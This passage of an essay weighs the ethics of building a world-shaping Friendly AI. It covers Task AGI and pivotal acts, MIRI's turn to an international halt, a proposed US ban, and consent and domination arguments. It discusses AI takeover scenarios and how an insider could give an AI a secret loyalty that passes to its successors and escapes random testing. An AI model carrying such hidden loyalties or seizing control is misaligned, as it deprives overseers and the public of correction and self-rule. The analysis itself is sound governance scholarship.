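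This is a good reply about safety, but it does nothing to restrain the tool's owner. Karnofsky, one of the Institute's critics, came closer to that problem in 2012 when he considered people who might turn a tool into an agent to gain power and get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone that greedy would ignore a theory of Friendliness too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He was already suggesting, then, that the Institute put less effort into designing a good AI and more into stopping people from building bad ones.

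### A Task AGI first and CEV later

The builders later moved towards an obedient AI. On Arbital, Yudkowsky described CEV as a goal for a project's second AI, and thought the first should probably be a Task AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. This is the same as Bostrom's genie. A Task AGI's operators don't have to get everything right in advance, because the AI can ask them questions before and during a job.

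CEV would give an AI an open-ended mission, and the programmers would first have to teach it what they meant by phrases like "know more". Yudkowsky thought that probably no one would manage this with the first machine smarter than humans. He considered a Task AGI the wiser plan if such a machine was 20 years away or less.

The Task AGI's job would be a *pivotal act*, a single decisive act to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that soon after one team learned to build a general AI, others would too, and within three months or two years one of them would keep increasing its AI's power until it killed everybody. The first team would have to prevent this, and he knew of nothing people could do without AI that would be enough. His usual illustration was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He offered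 it to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan. Once the danger had passed, people could take their time over CEV.

A Task AGI may be easier to build safely, but it makes the charge against its builders harder to answer. In 2004, Yudkowsky had ruled out giving the programmers a steering wheel, and the operators of a Task AGI have one, since they choose every job it does. He acknowledged this drawback. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it, before they have any special power, but the operators of a Task AGI face it for as long as they use the system. A team that promised to run CEV afterwards would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to.

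Even a cautious instruction would leave the team with great power. One commenter imagined asking the AI for the power to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, while disrupting the current world order as little as possible. This is about as close to doing nothing as a pivotal act can get, but it would still give the team a veto over everyone else's AI research.

People now disagree about how seriously the Institute itself ever planned to build a sovereign. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* first described the old plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but its author removed those words after discussing them with other people. The author remarks in a footnote that it now takes hard-to-find evidence to establish what was common knowledge on the same forum 12 years earlier.

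Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments* (2022) that a team does harm just by intending to build an AI and use it to shut down everyone else's. Outsiders who learn of the intention have good reason to distrust the team, which makes cooperation on safety harder and conflict more likely. Hanson had made a similar prediction in 2008.

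Critch also pointed out that although the world may need some way to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, it does not follow that one team must impose it alone. A team that could show how dangerous its technology was might persuade governments to act, and governments could enforce rules that a private company has no authority to make. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if governments would fail or act too late. He had some reason to predict this in 2021, when few politicians took the danger seriously, but it was still a prediction, and his own institute soon began trying to get governments to act in time.

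### From a pivotal act to a halt

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Malo Bourgon describes how much the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have changed. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003, the institute had turned to the problem of giving AI good goals. A research programme it started in 2017 had "largely failed" by 2020.

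In 2023, MIRI began to put most of its effort into getting governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had previously thought such an agreement so difficult that a technical solution seemed more promising. Its leaders then lost confidence that they would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians proved more receptive than they had expected. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, still considered the policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan more likely to succeed.

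MIRI's *Take Action* calls not building such systems "the obvious response" to the danger of extinction. But MIRI is asking everyone to abstain, and it has worked out in some detail what that would take. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that the United States and China would sign first and other countries could join.

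MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the treaty's main rules. They limit AI training by the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, it uses. Countries would have to report and monitor any training above 10²² operations and prohibit any above 10²⁴. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, over ten times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost very roughly $500,000, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could make powerful AI easier to build. If sanctions and other measures failed, countries could launch narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence.

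One person can decline to use a power by doing nothing, but countries can keep everyone from building a superintelligence only with inspectors, controls on chips and research, and a readiness to use force. Some people would still have great power over the future. Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the main decisions unanimously.

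This power would at least be more divided than the power to carry out a pivotal act, because neither government could change the main rules alone. It would also be narrower, because officials who could stop a training run could not use that power to redesign the world. But it would also apply to people in countries that had not signed, who might see an attack on their facilities much as Hanson expected people to see the launch of a Friendly AI.

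### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would make abstention national policy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying it. Individuals who tried to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

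Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the proposed ban would also cover "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify the system's own functions. Yudkowsky's original plan was based on an AI that could modify itself, so a law like this would have criminalized a project to build Friendly AI.

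If only the United States stopped, it would be abstaining alone, though as a country rather than a project. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement for this reason. The bill would make it American policy to seek such an agreement, but the same week President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI*.

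Some employees of AI companies support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Their position is consistent, because a person can think that resigning would change almost nothing, as in the example of the ten projects, and still want a law that stops everyone.

### What a halt would cost

The argument that inaction has victims also applies to a halt. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, used it to oppose the bill, calling a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Yudkowsky once made the same point about the sick and the poor to defend building a superintelligence. MIRI has not abandoned this argument. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if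 humanity never developed superintelligence.

A rough calculation shows how much a halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year out of roughly eight billion, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to lower it by about 15 points. MIRI believes that extinction is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, so it can easily accept a halt of that length. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent could justify a halt of at most about seven years, unless they also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

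A permanent ban is much harder to defend on these figures, because everyone alive today would eventually die under it. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, whereas MIRI's agreement is meant to last until people can build it safely, which could take decades.

Somebody would then have to decide when to end the pause. Bourgon expected regulators to struggle to tell when it was safe to proceed. He described an alternative from Nate Soares, another MIRI leader, to first make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human brains into computers, and then let them solve the problem. One commenter under the update replied that even the nicest person might accidentally destroy everyone after millions of years of experience at superhuman speed. The commenter wanted the pause to last until there was a global consensus to proceed and people had democratically accepted the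 remaining risk. Another commenter thought the right time to proceed was somewhere between a century away and never. A pause that needs everyone's agreement to end could easily become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome.

The builders were right that leaving things as they are is a choice, and governments that agreed to a halt would be responsible for the people it failed to save. But the possibility of a halt takes away the builders' best reason for acting alone, which was that someone worse would go ahead if they didn't. A project that relies on this reason now has to show that governments cannot stop the others, and lobbying against a halt weakens its case. If governments do refuse, the power is again there for someone to take, like the ring in Hanson's analogy. Even then, a project could claim only that its AI was the least dangerous one available, and people who had not asked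 for any AI would have no reason to treat that as permission.

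## Whether good intentions are enough: trust, consent and domination

Suppose the builders of a Friendly AI are sincere and can do what they promise. Other people might still object, because they cannot tell whether the builders are sincere and because they never agreed to the plan. Even if the AI treated them well, they would live under a power that nobody could resist.

### Checking the builders' promise

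Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that good intentions are "not only common, they're cheap". He meant that they do little to help programmers with a hard technical problem. They also do little to help outsiders decide whom to trust, since programmers who meant to rig CEV would profess the same intentions as honest ones.

Outsiders couldn't tell from the AI's conclusions whether its builders had rigged the extrapolation, because an honest one could horrify people just as much. Builders who had slipped in their own wish could answer every complaint by saying that people would want it too if they knew more. Outsiders would therefore have to inspect the procedure before launch and make sure that the machine was running the version they had inspected.

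A project that fears attack has a reason to keep inspectors out. In the comments under the same post, Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". A later commenter asked what the team would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the team added some favourite cause to CEV's programming. Secrecy would protect an honest project from its enemies, but it would also let any insider blackmail the team, and the public would never learn whether anyone had done so.

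Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what dishonest insiders could do in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. AI that could replace those soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. The leaders of a government or company could build AI openly loyal to them, or a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself. An insider could also give an AI a secret loyalty, and if that AI helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems that honest colleagues thought they controlled.

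Testing might not find such a loyalty. If it affects the AI's behaviour in one situation out of 100,000, auditors who try 10,000 situations at random have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, even if the AI can't recognise a test. Davidson and his colleagues also recommend strong internal security, published rules against helping anyone to seize power, and shared access to the most capable systems. An honest CEV project could adopt all of these measures, though auditors can learn only from what a developer lets them see, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed.

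Some of today's builders say that their own companies are a danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei ranked the groups he feared might use AI to take or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He found it "somewhat awkward" to include the companies, since he runs one. He wrote that AI companies have the data centres and the expertise, and could use their products to brainwash their users. The main thing they lack is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". The following month, he said that this concentration of power had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

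Sincere founders may also change once they have something to lose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) identifies the bleakest passage of Amodei's essay as his warning that AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all.

Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He compares the danger to the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. One kind of check he offers is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent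 body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he wants the industry to go further.

The same essay calls for mandatory outside testing of powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An AI secretly loyal to its company's leaders doesn't clearly fall under any of them, because those leaders would still control it. Amodei would let the government block a model only for these four risks, so that officials could not use the power for political ends. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves mostly promises and the companies' own governance to guard against the danger he sees in AI companies.

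### Agreement that nobody gave

An honest project that passed every audit would still lack people's actual consent. CEV relies on a prediction of what people would agree to, and philosophers have long debated whether such a prediction can replace agreement.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, raised the problem in *The Original Position*, a 1973 essay on Rawls. Suppose that on Monday you don't know what your painting is worth and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". It may help to show that an arrangement is fair, but then the reason to enforce the arrangement is its fairness, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing.

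Dworkin's example doesn't match CEV perfectly, because the buyer relies on what the painting's owner would have accepted before he knew its value, while CEV would rely on what people would want if they were better informed. But an owner who would have accepted a fair price if he had known more still hasn't sold the painting.

Isaiah Berlin made a harsher objection in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He accepted that people sometimes have good reason to force someone to do something for his own benefit. But he rejected the further claim that this isn't force, because the person's wiser self has willed it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a man would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses.

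Yudkowsky mostly avoided this mistake. He wrote in the 2004 paper that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match its conclusions. He described it as something humans had built that reflected humanity "in an odd but useful way". This is more modest than telling people that the machine's decisions are really their own. It also means he could not use CEV to claim the authority that real consent would have given him.

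He compared the help that CEV might give to "emergency first aid", which suggests a better defence. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient without asking because the patient would probably agree and may die before waking. But they are not allowed to operate on a conscious adult who refuses, even if they are sure the patient would thank them later. Most of humanity, like the conscious patient, is able to answer. The builders could say that there is no time to ask, or that asking would alert a reckless rival, but their case would then depend on an emergency that other people may not believe in.

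In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that an authority can be legitimate even over someone who rejects it. He imagines a flight attendant who organises help for the injured after a plane crash and orders a passenger to do as she says. The passenger refuses, but Estlund argues that the refusal is wrong and so doesn't free the passenger from her authority. If the world were about to end and only CEV could save it, the builders might say the same of anyone who refused them. But someone who doubts that a hard takeoff is coming, or who would rather have governments halt all such projects, isn't obviously wrong to refuse.

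David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates two things people want when they ask for autonomy. They want the last word over their own lives, and they want their lives to fit their deepest commitments. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter to the second. It may be fairest to say that if CEV worked, people would get a world that suited their values, but they would not have had the last word on whether to create it.

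The hypothetical agreement would not be unanimous either. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people, perfectly extrapolated, would agree on some proposition, and thought this might be enough to design whatever replaced the initial dynamic. In a population of eight billion, at least 1.4 billion people would still not agree after learning more and thinking longer.

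Some people may object to an AI extrapolating their wishes at all. Yudkowsky expected CEV to shut down harmlessly if it predicted that humans wouldn't want a "mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them. That would satisfy the objectors only if enough of humanity shared their view, and the AI would have to extrapolate people's wishes to find out.

### The libertarian's objection

Rovner, who had asked for a bill of rights, realized that his real worry was coercion. He told Yudkowsky that he was a "pure libertarian" and that CEV could force things on particular individuals. He thought libertarianism could hardly be an imposition, because it "is about not imposing your volition on others". Yudkowsky answered "Right!" and asked him to go one step further by promising not to impose libertarianism on humankind.

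Rovner asked what that could mean. Nobody was proposing to rewire people's minds, so he supposed it meant making them live in a society where they couldn't impose their wishes on one another. Yudkowsky said it meant choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf. Rovner thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable. "No one promised that moral caution would be comfortable," Yudkowsky replied. He said that refraining from taking over the world takes courage only when taking over seems like a good idea.

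His main argument was still that only a collective start can later be undone. If only an individual start could be undone, he said, he would have argued for starting with individuals. But an individual start would require the programmers to write permanent rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another.

This is a good argument against trusting programmers with the rules, but only humanity as a whole can use the way out that it preserves. Suppose 5 per cent of people want to live entirely by their own wishes and the other 95 per cent won't let them. Under a collective start, the 5 per cent have to stay. Under an individual start, the 95 per cent could still form a community with any rules they liked, as long as everyone in it had chosen to join. They would mainly lose the power to include people who refused. Rovner could reply that he was happy for humanity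 to lose that power permanently.

Yudkowsky's example of the infant shows that someone must sometimes decide for people who can't decide for themselves. Liberal societies already do this by giving parents authority over children. It doesn't follow that a majority should have similar authority over adults.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what a liberal would want an AI to respect. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who mainly want to fill their homes and backyards with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a sad waste, but a liberal would leave them alone, just as they would leave a stamp collector or a Mormon alone. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what other people do within their own sphere. He thinks it can be right to cross the boundaries of someone's sphere, but mostly to stop them from violating another person's boundaries,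 as when a parent tortures a child behind closed doors.

CEV doesn't start with this distinction. It would count one person's strong wish about a neighbour's backyard alongside the neighbour's own wish, unless the extrapolated people decided otherwise. Carlsmith understands why people who dislike imposing their will are drawn to a "universal compromise will" that combines everyone's preferences, but he thinks giving weight to every preference fails when some belong to sadists. He also admits that liberals disagree about where the boundaries lie. They argue about property, taxes and how far parents may control their children, so Rovner's programmers would have had to settle these disputes before they could leave everyone alone.

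### No divine right of democracy

Large societies never get everyone's consent, so democracies rely on votes. The builders could have put their plan to elected governments, but Yudkowsky rejected this in a message of 29 May 2003, later in the exchange started by Hibbard's call for regulation. "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility," he wrote. He thought democracy gave people only an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He expected democracy's "known bugs" to kill people if politicians took charge of the first superintelligence.

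Few democrats claim that voters are infallible. The philosopher Karl Popper valued democracy because it lets voters correct their mistakes by removing bad rulers without bloodshed. Yudkowsky's best reply would be that no election could correct a mistake if a superintelligence had already killed everyone. But a private team's mistake would be just as final, and fewer people would have had a chance to notice it beforehand.

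Even if the team knew better than Congress, that wouldn't give it the right to decide. Estlund objects to rule by experts by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Yudkowsky had partly accepted this when he wrote that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He applied the principle to what the AI would do, but left the programmers to decide whether to build it and when to switch it on.

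He could fairly have pointed out that Congress doesn't represent humanity. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. If Congress had approved a Friendly AI, the other 96 per cent would have had no more say than if the Institute had acted alone, whereas CEV would at least take their wishes into account.

James Hughes (2007), a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, offered a democratic alternative in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He agreed that AI beyond the human level was likely and very dangerous, and he called the Friendly AI project a good one. But he considered it magical thinking to expect "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory to solve all the world's problems. He wanted people with vast power to be friendly and accountable too, and he expected the project to teach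 more about how to achieve this than about machines.

Hughes proposed to license "superpowers", much as states license drivers. If only governments should own nuclear weapons, he said, perhaps only governments should own the most powerful AIs. He noted that 40 countries had already agreed, in the 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement, to restrict trade in some supercomputers and cryptographic software. But he thought an international police force that hunted for rogue AIs would probably need powerful AI itself, and he compared its officers to a soldier trying to control an elephant on the battlefield.

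His proposal deals with permission better than the builders' plan does, at least in countries where voters can remove the government. It deals less well with abuse, because public ownership protects people only while they can still make the government listen. Amodei ranks democracies second among the dangers because AI needs so few operators that a government could bypass the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own citizens.

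### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that good intentions would not be enough even if the AI itself had them. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many people took this as a reason to make sure the machines would be kind, but Sparrow thinks we would still be pets even if they were.

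He relies on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that has nothing to do with the American party. Its leading modern theorist, Philip Pettit, says that people are unfree if they are subject to domination, meaning that somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a gentle master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Sparrow's argument can be set out in seven steps:

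1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. Interference is arbitrary unless the people affected can contest it and, if they remain unconvinced, stop it.
4. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
5. Good motives do not remove this capacity.
6. A Friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate humanity.
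7. Anyone who thinks that AI research may lead to superintelligence has a strong reason to halt it.

The builders can't easily deny the fourth premise, because Sparrow borrows it from them. They worked on Friendliness because they thought nobody could restrain a superintelligence that wanted to do harm.

Sparrow considers an AI that acts only as humanity's executive, listening to people's deliberations and carrying out what they decide. He thinks this fails because citizens are free under a government only if they can check its power when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. He then imagines an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He admits this case pushes republican ideas "to their limits", but holds that people would still be at its mercy, since it could harm them if it wanted to. To leave them free, its design would have to make it *impossible* for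 it to want this. He doubts anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and warns that locking in its motives might also lock in a mistaken idea of what is good for people.

He adds Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He thinks people who depended on an AI's goodwill would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. This part of the argument is weaker, because an AI that followed a fixed procedure would have no vanity to flatter.

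### How the builders could reply

Pettit calls interference arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow people's interests "according to their own judgements". The builders could reply that CEV's interference would not be arbitrary, because its only goal is to follow people's judgements and so it would have to follow them. This reply rejects Sparrow's second and third premises as he applies them. But CEV would follow the judgements people would make if they knew more. If people protested, the AI might answer that their better-informed selves approved, while Pettit wants people to be able to contest power with the judgements they have now.

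When someone asked what would happen if a person disagreed with the CEV, Yudkowsky suggested that complete silence from it might be a fitting response. He guessed that an AI that debated with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would do harm, because people might start asking it for answers they ought to work out for themselves. He wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". He meant to protect human independence, but republican freedom requires that people be able to demand reasons from whoever has power over them.

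He had three other ideas that bear on Sparrow's argument. One was that the AI would vanish once nobody needed it. This denies the fourth premise, but only for the period after the AI has gone. If the AI left nothing behind, the answer would be complete, but people could then build another superintelligence, perhaps a hostile one. Anything the AI left in place to prevent this would have much of the AI's old power. His own rule also stopped him from programming the AI to withdraw, so he could only hope that extrapolated humanity would choose it.

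Another was that CEV should set "a small set of universal background rules" and leave the details of people's lives alone. The rules would work like laws of nature and be few enough for people to learn them all. His example of an existing rule was that people age, weaken and die. In 2008 he said that such a world would have no more of a "God to rule over us all" than the present one, unless ageing counts as a malevolent God. This denies the second premise, because only an agent can dominate anyone. Gravity restricts what people can do, but it doesn't dominate them as a master dominates a slave.

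The comparison works only if nobody can change the rules at will. Yet Yudkowsky also promised that people could correct a mistake: "If we scream, the rules change". Something would then have to decide which screams to act on, and it would have the power that Sparrow objects to. If nothing could change the rules, nobody would be dominating anyone, but people would have to live with the builders' mistakes forever. Yudkowsky preferred rules that people can understand, which would help them plan their lives under either arrangement. But he thought humanity might choose such rules later, and didn't include them in the initial dynamic.

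Yudkowsky's third idea was a gradual move to direct voting. People's present decisions would count for something from the start, but the AI could overrule them if it predicted that their future selves would "shriek in horror". As people grew wiser, their decisions would come to match their extrapolated wishes, until a direct vote could settle matters. He thought this would follow naturally from CEV, without a special rule. People could then eventually stop the AI, but only once it judged that they had grown up enough.

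Colonial governments made similar promises of self-rule to people they considered unready. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Unlike colonial governments, a CEV would have no interests of its own to protect by delaying, so the suspicion of bad faith would be weaker. Republicans would still object that a vote counts for little if it takes effect only because the AI chooses to honour it. Carlsmith observes that in the world Yudkowsky describes, only hard power and ethics can make anyone respect a boundary. The AI would have all the hard power, so only its ethics would protect people's votes and their backyards.

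The builders could also argue that Sparrow asks for too much. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), points out that a large enough group of your fellow citizens could always overpower you. If the mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free, so a sensible account of freedom has to consider how likely interference is. This argument denies the first premise, and it is the builders' best reply to the case of an AI that is guaranteed to stay friendly. It helps them less in practice, because they could not offer a guarantee that outsiders could check. Fellow citizens would also have to organise, and some might refuse to join, while an AI would face neither difficulty.

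Sparrow's argument counts at least as strongly against a superintelligence that obeys its owners. Amodei writes that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. Rulers with an obedient AI could do without those people, and citizens would lose the power to overthrow the government, which Sparrow calls the ultimate check. Citizens would then be at the mercy of particular people with ambitions and grudges. If the only choices were a superintelligence that obeyed its owners and a CEV that nobody owned, a republican might prefer the CEV.

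A halt is another option if governments can agree on one, and Sparrow calls for it in his conclusion. He allows that there might be circumstances in which "we should agree to become AI's pet", so he treats the loss of freedom as a very serious loss that people might still decide to accept. But builders who launched a Friendly AI without asking would have made that decision for everyone else.
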